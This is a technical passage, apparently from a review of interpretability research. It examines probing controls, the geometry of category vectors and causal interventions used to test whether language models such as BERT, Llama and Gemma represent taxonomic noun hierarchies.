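Researchers have also questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for new words, so the task may be too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses a prompt instead of a classifier scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective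 method in the experiment, although another test had suggested the opposite. The control score can mislead because a hidden state normally contains information about which word it belongs to, and a control task requires nothing else.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes comparing probes by code length instead of accuracy. This is the length of the shortest code that would convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The code is longer when a probe needs many examples or a complicated rule to reach a given accuracy.

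#### Shuffled labels

A simpler control is to shuffle the training labels at random. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that classified the evidence a model had retrieved into three types. Across thirteen models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, which is almost exactly chance.

The shuffled-label check is useful for catching programming errors, such as test answers leaking into the probe's input, but it is a very weak test for memorisation. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that had memorised the whole training set would score at chance on the test set.

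Shuffling labels is much more informative when the probe can still use the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

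The same method would work for noun pairs if the experimenter shuffled "true" and "false" only among pairs that end in the same noun. In the first toy list, this changes almost no labels, because all 40 pairs ending in "animal" are true, so a probe would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. In the balanced list, shuffling preserves only the 50 per cent rate of true pairs for each final noun, so a much higher score on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would mean that the probe needs the first noun.

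#### Random vectors

Experimenters can also keep the labels and replace the hidden states with random numbers. A probe trained on these can still learn how common each label is, so its score is a better baseline than 1 divided by the number of labels. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) instead shuffles the real vectors among the examples. Shuffling has the advantage of preserving the vectors' overall distribution, including any quirks that make a probe easier or harder to train.

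None of these controls can detect a probe that has learned only how general each noun is. The hidden states encode generality, which predicts the real labels, and randomising the labels or vectors removes that connection. A probe that compared only the nouns' generality would therefore be highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but for noun pairs that isn't enough evidence, because the probe may be using generality alone.

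### Untrained networks, static vectors and word counts

The next group of controls replaces the model with something simpler, such as an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does nearly as well on that network, the model's training can't explain most of the score.

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's ordinary word vectors through an untrained network and trained a linear probe on the output. The probe tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly, compared with 97.2 per cent for ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent for its second. The second layer's accuracy was almost the same as the untrained network's, but its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. This suggests that the probe relied more on the identity of the words when it used the untrained network.

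Recent work has found the same problem in newer models and methods. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on a trained model and 84 per cent on a randomly initialised one, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features that people can try to interpret. Features from untrained models got interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those from trained ones, so finding an interpretable feature is not enough to show that a model has learned a concept.

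*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to emotion. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe on its hidden states predicted whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative more accurately than one would expect from an untrained model.

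The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised versions of the model and checking whether the real model's result exceeds theirs. This is a stricter test than beating chance, because some effects are well above chance but no larger than those from a random network.

For noun pairs under a word-disjoint split, a probe on an untrained network should score close to chance, since the network's random vectors contain no information about what the nouns mean. If it scores higher, the probe is probably using the spelling, the number of tokens or the sentence. Compounds are a likely cause. "Steamboat" and "boat" are different words, so both can be in the test set without breaking the split, but their vectors may come partly from the same token. Leaving out nouns that contain their own hypernym would remove this overlap.

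Static vectors are a more demanding baseline because they contain information about meaning. In the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, BERT beat static vectors by only 0.33 points when both nouns were new, a lead too small to matter. A probe that does well on static vectors may still have detected the relation, but it can do so from ordinary word statistics, so we learn little from the result about what the language model adds.

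The simplest baseline is a classifier trained only on each noun's frequency and its length in letters or tokens, with no vectors. Category nouns such as "animal" and "tool" tend to be shorter and more common than their hyponyms. This holds for new words too, so a word-disjoint split doesn't remove this cue. Frequency also affects the model. When Ravichander and colleagues had BERT fill in the category, the nouns it got right occurred 5,098 times in Wikipedia on average, compared with 4,360 for those it got wrong. Published hypernymy scores should not be taken at face value without this baseline, which takes a few minutes to run.

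### An experiment with most of the controls

Cao and colleagues combined more of these precautions than the other experiments described so far. Their nouns came from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in which people had marked the WordNet sense of each noun, so they knew whether a particular "bat" was an animal or a club. They left out names, abbreviations and phrases. They also left out the first word of each sentence, because a left-to-right model has no context for it.

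Their probe chose among seven labels: hypernymy, hyponymy, the two directions of the part-whole relation, synonymy, antonymy and unrelated. Hypernymy had 3,571 pairs of senses. Because the same nouns occur in many sentences, these produced 769,979 pairs of word occurrences, an average of about 216 each, and common nouns contributed far more than rare ones.

The experimenters divided the nouns into four groups by dictionary form, so "leg" and "legs" stayed together, and held out each group in turn. They repeated this ten times with different groups. For hypernymy, by the calculation above, each probe trained on roughly 2,000 pairs of senses and was tested on about 220.

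They then trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted the score it got on them. The table gives the hypernymy results after this subtraction. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps. The static vectors came from fastText.

| Measure | Static vectors | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the relation (F1) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
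| Directionality | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Transitivity | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The positive scores in the first row are the best evidence so far for generalisation, because they mean that all four sets of vectors contain some information about hypernymy that carries over to new nouns. Unlike BERT in the earlier experiment, Llama and ModernBERT do about twice as well as static vectors. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a fastText vector has 300 numbers and a Llama vector has 4,096, so the probe on Llama had far more weights. Llama's own vectors at the input to the first layer, before it has processed any context, would be a fairer baseline.

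#### Direction

Directionality scores, which require the right answer in both orders, were low for every model. The best score for hyponymy was 0.17, again from Llama. If a probe recognised half the pairs in each order, and its results in the two orders were independent, it would be right in both orders for only a quarter of the pairs, so a modest score on single pairs leads to a low directionality score.

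Llama's raw scores were 0.25 here and 0.49 for single pairs. These are different measures, but comparing them suggests that the main difficulty was recognising the relation at all, rather than telling its two directions apart. The experimenters removed one of the two orders of every pair from the data, so the probe can't have seen the reversed version of a pair in training.

#### Transitivity

To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues trained the probes only on direct steps such as robin–bird, then tested them on pairs two to nine steps apart in WordNet, such as robin–animal. This is stricter than earlier work. In a 2022 study they cite by Lin and Ng, a classifier that got both short steps right also got the long one right about 80 per cent of the time, but its training data included long steps.

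The scores fell as the nouns got further apart. Llama's score stayed above 0.10 for pairs up to six steps apart and dropped below zero at nine steps, where the probe on random vectors scored higher. Cao and colleagues suggest that nouns many steps apart occur in very different contexts. For example, sentences about gyms and buildings both describe places that contain things, but a sentence about "objects" could be about almost anything.

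A probe that only compared how general the two nouns are should do better on gym–object than on gym–building, because the difference in generality is larger. The actual probe did worse on the longer steps, so it must also have used how closely the nouns are related. At long distances it may have mistaken hypernyms for unrelated words, which was one of its seven options. A combination of generality and relatedness would still fit both results, so the experiment also needed false pairs such as whale–fish.

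#### Nouns and their sentences

Llama's directionality score depended almost entirely on the nouns themselves. Removing the nouns lowered it by 0.17 on average, and distorting the context lowered it by 0.02. For transitivity, removing the nouns cost 0.24, while distorting the context raised the score by 0.07. In ModernBERT, context mattered slightly more than the nouns for direct hypernymy but less for the longer steps. (One passage in the paper reverses the roles of noun and context for direct pairs, but the tables and the abstract agree with each other.)

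The nouns in the test set were new, so Llama's reliance on them can't be lexical memorisation. It is consistent with Llama storing something about a noun's place among categories with the noun itself, but also with Llama storing how general the noun is and what topics it belongs to.

#### Why the scores look so low

It is tempting to set 0.25 beside the 0.75 that *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports for the same Llama model and conclude that two thirds of the earlier result was an illusion. The figures are not on the same scale. The 0.75 is an accuracy with nothing subtracted. Cao and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of pairs labelled hypernymy that really are) with recall (the share of real hypernymy pairs that the probe finds):

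F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Llama, the F1 was 0.49 before subtraction and 0.25 after, so the random-vector probe must have scored 0.24. A perfect probe would get 0.76 after subtraction, so 0.25 is about a third of the maximum.

Subtracting the random-vector probe's score matters even more for transitivity. Llama scored 0.55 before the subtraction, higher than for direct pairs, but the random-vector probe scored 0.40, so Llama's advantage was 0.15. A probe can score that well by guessing because the transitivity test contained only hypernymy and hyponymy, in equal numbers. One that guessed "hypernymy" for a random 40 per cent of the pairs would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4, giving an F1 of 0.44.

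Some of the experimental choices may also have lowered the scores. The final layer may not be the best for a left-to-right model, and Llama could not relate the nouns to each other because they were in separate sentences. The bilinear probe can detect only patterns that its formula can express, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear probe might find more.

The probe's size is another likely cause. For Llama, the probe had about 117 million weights across the seven labels and learned hypernymy from roughly 2,000 pairs of senses. Hewitt and Liang found that they could severely restrict their probes' weight matrices with little loss of accuracy, and doing the same here might raise the scores.

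A low score after all these controls is more informative than a high one without them. However, even a word-disjoint split protects only against memorised words. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that rated the proficiency of language learners beat a baseline by 0.141 on texts from the collections they had trained on, but by only 0.043 on texts from other collections. Pairs from WordNet and pairs from feature norms also differ in many ways, so a probe trained on one should have to perform well on the other.

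### A checklist of controls

| Control | Failure it reveals | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the second noun alone | The probe ignores the first noun | Nearly the same score as with both nouns |
| Each category noun equally often in true and false pairs | The probe has memorised which categories are usually true | The score falls sharply after balancing |
| Word-disjoint split | The probe has learned separate rules for particular words | The score falls sharply on new nouns |
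| All sentences about a pair on one side of the split | The probe recognises pairs from training | The score falls when the sentences stay together |
| Fixed random label for each word, on a random split | The probe is large enough to memorise the vocabulary | A high score on the random labels |
| Labels shuffled among pairs with the same second noun | The probe uses only how often each category is true | Shuffled labels score about as well as real ones |
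| Random vectors | The score comes from the proportions of the labels | Little left after subtraction |
| Untrained network | The probe uses spelling, length or position | A score well above chance |
| Static word vectors | The language model adds nothing to ordinary word statistics | Nearly the same score as with hidden states |
| Frequency and length alone | The probe detects common or short words | A score close to the full probe's |
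| Both orders of each pair | The probe detects that nouns are related but not which is the category | The same label in both orders |
| Pairs from a different source | The probe has learned the quirks of one data set | The score falls on the new source |

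## Testing for a hierarchy of categories

To form a taxonomy, pairs must fit together as well as be individually correct. In one example, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* traces a dolphin's ancestry through the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The first step correctly places the dolphin in Cetacea, the group that contains whales, but the second places it among the fish. If each pair were scored separately, this answer would be half right, but the two steps are inconsistent because cetaceans are mammals.

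In a hierarchy, many members share a parent, so whatever marks "raven" as a bird inside the model should also mark "sparrow" and "robin" as birds. The levels should also be consistent, so that whatever marks a raven as a bird includes what marks it as an animal. Cao and colleagues' transitivity test covers part of this, and the models scored low on it after the baseline was subtracted. However, the test still scores one pair of nouns at a time.

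Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) and Aspillaga and colleagues (2021) made early attempts to recover the depth of words in WordNet and the structure of its hierarchy from language models. Later researchers have studied what geometric form a hierarchy takes in a model's vectors.

### A category as a vector

The best-known answer comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the last step of the computation, in which a model turns its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector for this purpose, called its unembedding vector. For any two tokens, the model's log odds are

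log [P(raven) / P(salmon)] = h · (g_raven − g_salmon)

where h is the final hidden state and g is a token's unembedding vector. Adding a vector v to h therefore changes the log odds by v · (g_raven − g_salmon), whatever the sentence was.

Suppose v is meant to represent "animal" and nothing else. Adding it should make animal words more likely than other words, but it shouldn't favour ravens over salmon, because both are animals. The product v · g must then be the same for every animal word. By the same reasoning it must be the same for every other word, and we can choose the origin of the space so that this second value is zero. With a suitable length for v, the condition becomes

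v_animal · g_y = |v_animal|² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't

Adding v_animal also shouldn't favour birds over other animals. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the step from "animal" to "bird" must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal":

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

A child category's vector is thus its parent's vector plus a difference perpendicular to the parent. For example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), bird (2, 1, 0) and fish (2, 0, 1). The difference between bird and animal is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with animal is zero. Bird and fish have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal part. Vectors get longer further down the hierarchy because each level adds a perpendicular component.

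Sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, any movement along that line that made fish more likely would also change the relative probabilities of bird and mammal.

All these angles depend on a transformation called whitening. Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector and rescale the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

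g_y = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ_y − mean of γ)

Here γ_y is the token's original vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. A matching change to the hidden states leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average without rescaling, the perpendicular pattern disappeared.

### Evidence from WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They report largely similar results for Llama 3 8B. For each WordNet sense, they collected all the words below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal word and an animal word. They kept the senses with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun senses and 364 verb senses.

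Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to look for a direction along which the category's words have nearly equal values and stand apart from the rest of the vocabulary. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. This is good evidence that Gemma's vectors for the members of a category have something in common.

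The test of the hierarchy's levels used the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. This cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as the theory predicts.

The researchers also calculated the effect of adding the difference between the vectors for two parent categories to the final hidden state. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The same move changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average.

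The changes varied widely around that second average, with a standard deviation of 1.22. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds between one reptile word and one mammal word by about 3.4. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from all the words, including those on which they measured the effect. Because the change in log odds is the same for every sentence, the result follows from the geometry of the output vectors and doesn't show whether the earlier layers compute anything hierarchical.

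### Do nonsense categories look the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any set of words would produce this geometry. They ran the original code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. In each case the plots looked much like those for animals.

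They attribute this to high dimensionality. Two random vectors of 2,048 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to perpendicular. If all the word vectors are perpendicular, the formula for parents and children holds for any nested lists, even arbitrary ones.

A list that Kiho Park uses to illustrate the problem makes this easy to check. Let the "child" category be dog, sandwich and running, and let the "parent" add France, scientist and diamond. Give the six words perpendicular vectors of length one, and represent each category by the average of its words:

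parent · child = 3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/6

parent · parent = 6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/6

parent · (child − parent) = 0

The categories mean nothing, yet the child is exactly its parent plus a perpendicular difference. (Golechha and colleagues' own example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2 rather than 0 for the corresponding formula. Averaging repairs it.)

#### The reply

Kiho Park agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and described the ones his team had since added. He also objected that the plot for emotions, which was supposed to compare joy with sadness, used no estimate of the vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22.

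Joy and sadness are both emotions, and the theory predicts that siblings share their parent's vector. If the part they share is smaller than the parts that distinguish them, we should expect a modest positive cosine, such as 0.22. Golechha and colleagues might not find that value reassuring, because they had expected opposites such as joy and sadness to point in opposite directions.

One new baseline gave each category a random parent. The cosine between the parent and the difference (child − parent) was then far from zero. High dimensions alone don't make this cosine zero, because the parent appears in both vectors. If child and parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71. A cosine of zero therefore needs another cause, which in the nonsense example was the overlap between the lists.

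The most useful baseline removes part of that overlap. Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. Suppose that in the six-word example the child's sample is dog and sandwich, and the parent's is sandwich, running, France and scientist. Only "sandwich" is in both:

parent · (child − parent) = 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8

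The nonsense hierarchy no longer passes the test, and neither do Gemma's shuffled vectors. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while those for the original vectors stayed close to zero.

This largely answers the criticism about perpendicular levels, at least for WordNet categories. Golechha and colleagues don't report the split-sample test for their emotions and nonsense words, so that would be the natural next experiment.

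The critics' objection to the simplex result is stronger. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one line or plane, so finding that four categories form a tetrahedron doesn't support the theory. Kiho Park replied that the theory also predicts that individual words should lie at the corners, though he concedes that in practice they are somewhat scattered.

### Hierarchies from word counts

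The split-sample test checks whether different samples of animal words produce nearly the same vector. A model with clusters of similar words nested inside larger clusters would probably pass, even if it didn't represent the smaller cluster as a kind of the larger one.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why such clusters would form. They measured how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict, and compared this with the number of steps between them in WordNet. The excess fell roughly exponentially:

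excess co-occurrence = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps)

On this curve, a pair one step apart, such as tree–plant, has a value of 0.57. Bird–fish, two steps apart through "animal", has a value of 0.17, and bird–tree, four steps apart, has a value of 0.01.

Nava and Wyart then prove that for vectors built from such counts, in an idealised tree with two branches at every fork, the strongest pattern has the same sign for all the words. The next separates the largest branches, such as animals and plants, and later patterns separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors, which depend only on co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

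A geometry that looks hierarchical can therefore arise from co-occurrence counts, without any label for which word names the broader category. Nava and Wyart conclude that it need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their tests used binary trees and left out ambiguous words, and finding the same pattern in word2vec and Gemma doesn't prove that Gemma learned it from co-occurrence. Still, word statistics are the simpler explanation, and a claim that Gemma's output vectors reflect more than that needs evidence that word2vec vectors can't reproduce.

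### Mapping a child's hidden state to its parent's

Park and colleagues' method has two limits. It applies only to the fixed vectors at the output, and only to words that are single tokens. The experiment that produced the dolphin example avoids both by using hidden states from the middle layers. The experimenters built a separate linear map for each domain and each depth in the hierarchy, so the step from a city to its country has one map and the step from a country to its region has another:

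parent state ≈ W × child state + b

In Llama 3.1 8B, the child's state comes from layer 12 and the parent's from layer 21. To get W, the experimenters calculate how the later state responds to small changes in the earlier one and average the result over eight examples, rather than fitting W to a list of correct answers. W therefore approximates what the model does between the two layers.

The experimenters next apply the inverse of the map to the hidden state for "Japan", which produces a direction that serves as a prototype for things that are part of Japan. To classify a new place, such as Osaka, they choose the parent whose prototype has the largest dot product with the hidden state for "Osaka".

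The method can handle parents that were absent from training. The experimenters split each hierarchy by its top-level branches. For places, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. This is a demanding test, because Ravichander and colleagues' probe on BERT did badly on categories that were absent from its training.

The test may be less demanding than it seems, though. The parent's name follows the child's in the prompt, so the hidden state at "Japan" can also reflect the city before it. If the prototype for Japan includes states from prompts about the test cities, it may contain information about those cities. Taking the parent's state from a text that mentions no children would avoid this problem.

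#### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

The table shows the accuracy of the maps and of a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier used for comparison. This classifier can't predict a category it wasn't trained on, so the experimenters included some of the test data in its training. The last two columns show the share of interventions that succeeded, first with a multiple-choice prompt and then with an unfinished sentence such as "Osaka is part of".

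| Domain | Example of a step | Accuracy | Comparison classifier | Interventions, multiple choice | Interventions, plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Cairo → Egypt | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Research topics | Information Systems → Computer Science | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| People | Lionel Messi → soccer player | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Organisations | Toyota → automotive company | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
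| Organisms | panther → Carnivora | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The maps did better than the comparison classifier in every domain, despite the classifier's advantage. Accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations, but the domains can't be compared fairly on these figures because each is an average over levels with very different numbers of candidates. For places, the lowest level has 168 countries and the highest has five continents.

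To intervene, the experimenters subtract the original parent's prototype from the child's hidden state and add another's, scaling the change to the size of the state:

new state = state + β × |state| × (v_target − v_original)

Here v is a prototype and β sets the strength of the edit. One edit for the baseball player Hank Aaron counted as a success because it made "soccer player" more probable than "baseball player". An edit meant to change LeBron James's label from "basketball player" to "tennis player" failed.

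The interventions succeeded more often with the plain sentence than with the multiple-choice prompt in all five domains. With the multiple-choice prompt, the success rate ranged from 0.35 for research topics to 0.67 for places. Success with that prompt might only mean that the edit pushed the model from one listed candidate parent to another, but the plain sentence lists no options for the test item.

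#### Larger models did no better

The experimenters compared four models on the items that all four had answered correctly. These are the results for organisms, with the multiple-choice prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Interventions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The smallest model did best on both measures. The experimenters suggest that the largest, Qwen3 14B, may not linearly encode the information that influences its predictions. The results for plain sentences make this doubtful. Even a crude method, which uses the average of the hidden states of a category's members as the prototype, changed 54 per cent of Qwen3 14B's predictions about organisms in plain sentences, compared with 15 per cent in multiple choice. A linear edit can evidently work in this model, so the low figure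 for multiple choice probably has more to do with the prompt.

#### One hierarchy or several

The experimenters also varied how many dimensions the inverse map could use. Scores were highest at about 150 to 250 dimensions, although the models' hidden states have between 3,072 and 5,120. They conclude that a model encodes hierarchical information in a fairly small subspace.

I would be more cautious about using the number to measure the hierarchy's size, because inverting a matrix estimated from eight examples also amplifies noise.

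Discarding the weakest dimensions would probably improve results for any relation, so the experiment needs a non-hierarchical relation for comparison, such as that between a country and its currency.

The subspaces differ between domains. When the experimenters built a map from one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but interventions succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The directions that change Llama's answer about an athlete evidently differ from those that change its answer about a city. This counts against a single "is a kind of" direction for every domain.

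The experimenters argue that the hierarchies nevertheless have a similar shape. They treated each domain's prototypes as a cloud of points, recorded how clusters and loops appear and disappear as the points are joined over increasing distances, and compared these records. The difference was typically 0.3 to 2.5 between two hierarchical domains, and about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and random nouns from ordinary texts.

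The comparison is uneven because the prototypes are averages that were passed through the inverse map and scaled to length one, while the random nouns' states came directly from the model. Unless the experimenters rescaled those states too, the difference in length alone could account for much of the gap. A fairer baseline would assign the children random parents and repeat the same procedure.

#### What the items can test

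Before the experiment, the team removed every item that the model answered wrongly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 1,959 of the 4,464 lowest-level research topics. The accuracies therefore measure how well a linear map recovers relations the model already gets right, not how much of the hierarchy the model gets right overall.

Most of the items also aren't taxonomic pairs like raven–bird, where the first noun names a kind of the second. Cairo is part of Egypt. Many of the other items are named individuals, such as Lionel Messi, who is a soccer player but not a kind of soccer player. Research topics are more or less just grouped under fields. Organisms come closest to ordinary hypernymy, and they have an accuracy of 0.72 and a success rate of 0.57 for interventions in multiple choice. However, Llama's filtered data has only 389 organisms at the lowest level, and some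 of their parents are scientific names such as Cetacea.

The scores also treat each step separately, which is how a dolphin can be classed as a fish. A city is three steps from its continent, and the average accuracy for places was 0.68. If errors at the three levels were independent, at most 31 per cent of cities would get the right country, region and continent. The errors may well be related, so the real share could be higher. But the published examples include Leping, a place in China that the maps assign to India, then to Eastern Asia, then to Asia. Counting the chains that are right at every step would test more directly whether the levels form a hierarchy.

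## Testing whether the model uses the relation

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose one number in a hidden state is 1 for taxonomic pairs and 0 for all others, but every later component multiplies that number by zero. A probe could use the number to label every pair correctly, even though removing it would not change the model's answers. Something similar can happen in real models. A noun's hidden state contains a lot of information about the contexts in which the noun occurs, and a probe may be able to compute the category from that information even if the model never does.

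Experimenters can test whether the model uses the relation by changing its hidden state and checking whether its answers change. They can remove a direction from the state, add one, or replace the state with one from another input.

### Removing, adding and swapping

#### Removing a direction

The experimenter first needs a direction that distinguishes taxonomic pairs from other pairs, such as the weights of a linear probe, scaled to length one. Call it u. The edit calculates how far the hidden state h extends along u and subtracts that part:

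edited state = h − (h · u) u

If h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then h · u is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6u from h gives the edited state (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with u is zero. The experimenter runs the rest of the model from the edited state and compares its new answers with the old ones.

Removing the direction gives evidence that the model uses the relation if the model gets much worse at questions like "Is a raven a bird?" but not at other questions of similar difficulty. Removing a random direction should also do much less harm. Even then, the direction may carry something besides the relation, such as how general the second noun is, and the model may have used that instead. The edit can also produce a state unlike any that the model normally computes, which could disrupt the later layers for reasons unrelated to the relation.

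If nothing changes, the model may still use the relation. It may have a second copy of the information at another token, or later layers may recompute it from the two nouns.

#### Adding a direction

Here the experimenter adds a multiple of u to the state:

edited state = h + αu

The number α sets the strength of the edit. For a false pair such as raven–person, adding the direction for taxonomic pairs should make the model more likely to answer that a raven is a person. The effect should grow with α, at least at first.

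Adding the direction may make the model say yes to any question, which an experimenter can check by asking whether Paris is in Germany. A large α can also push the state so far from its usual range that the answers become meaningless. In layers near the output, adding a vector for "bird" can directly raise the probability of bird words, whatever the sentence.

Even a clean result shows only that the model responds to the direction when someone adds it. Ordinary sentences may never activate the direction strongly enough to affect the model's output.

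#### Swapping states

A swap uses two inputs, called the base and the source:

1. Run the model on the source, such as "Is a salmon a fish?", and save the hidden state at one token and layer.
2. Run the model on the base, such as "Is a raven a person?", and put the saved state in the same place.
3. Let the model finish, and record its answer to the base question.

If the state carries only the relation, the answer should change from no to yes. If the source is another false pair, such as salmon–tool, the answer should stay no. An edit that merely disrupts the model will usually fail this second test.

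The saved state is at least one the model really computed, but it also contains everything else the model had computed at that point, including the word "fish". After the swap, the model might treat the base as "Is a raven a fish?" and correctly answer no, even if it uses the relation. In later layers, the state may already contain the answer "yes", so the swap would transfer the answer instead of the relation. Questions like "Is it false that a salmon is a fish?" help to separate the relation from the answer, because the relation holds but the answer is no.

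### Swapping states in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 2,678 examples in which the two sentences differ by a single noun, and one noun is a hypernym of the other.

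Negation makes the task harder. If three children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. If they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, so "not" reverses the direction of the inference. A short procedure solves every example:

1. Work out which of the two nouns is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the result.

BERT, trained on a standard inference dataset, got 94.4 per cent of the examples without "not" right, but only 2.2 per cent of those with it. It evidently treated both kinds alike, which is unsurprising because only 38 examples in its training data had negation in both sentences. After further training on some of the negated examples, it scored 90.0 per cent on 200 held-out ones with new nouns. These nouns were not very varied, however, as 152 of the 200 examples involved "dog" or "building".

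A much simpler model, which ignores word order, scored 95.5 per cent on the same test, although its score on ordinary inference fell from 78.9 to 65.9. Accuracy on the test therefore isn't enough to tell how a model solves it, so Geiger and colleagues looked inside BERT. They considered 36 places where it might store the result of the first step, covering the two nouns and a special token at the start of the input in each of the twelve layers. Linear probes could detect the result at 34 of them. BERT probably doesn't use all 34, and probing doesn't identify the ones it does use.

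#### Seven million swaps

The researchers then swapped states between examples. Suppose the base goes from "not trees" to "not elms", which is a valid inference, and the source goes from pugs to dogs. The more general noun comes first in the base and second in the source. If the state taken from the source encodes which noun is more general, BERT should now classify the inference about elms as invalid.

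Testing every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken well over 200 million swaps. The team instead tried a random selection and chose the most promising place, the third layer at the noun in the second sentence. Testing every pair there took about seven million swaps. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect, and found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. Together these make up 9 per cent of the dataset.

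If each swap had come out right or wrong at random, even one group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But that baseline is easy to beat, because edits to similar sentences tend to have similar effects. The largest group contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the group covers a coherent area of meaning, and conclude that BERT follows the procedure at least in part. They add that they searched only one place thoroughly and replaced whole vectors, so BERT may follow it on more examples than they found.

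It is less clear that BERT uses hypernymy. Every pair in the dataset is taxonomic in one order or the other, with no pairs like raven–person, so BERT can succeed by identifying the more general noun without determining whether the nouns are related. A state at "dogs" that encoded only that "dogs" is a fairly general noun could produce many of the same effects. The experiment also used a version of BERT that the researchers had trained on this task. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to use the relative generality of two nouns, but it doesn't show that BERT did so before that training.

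### Passing a property from birds to robins

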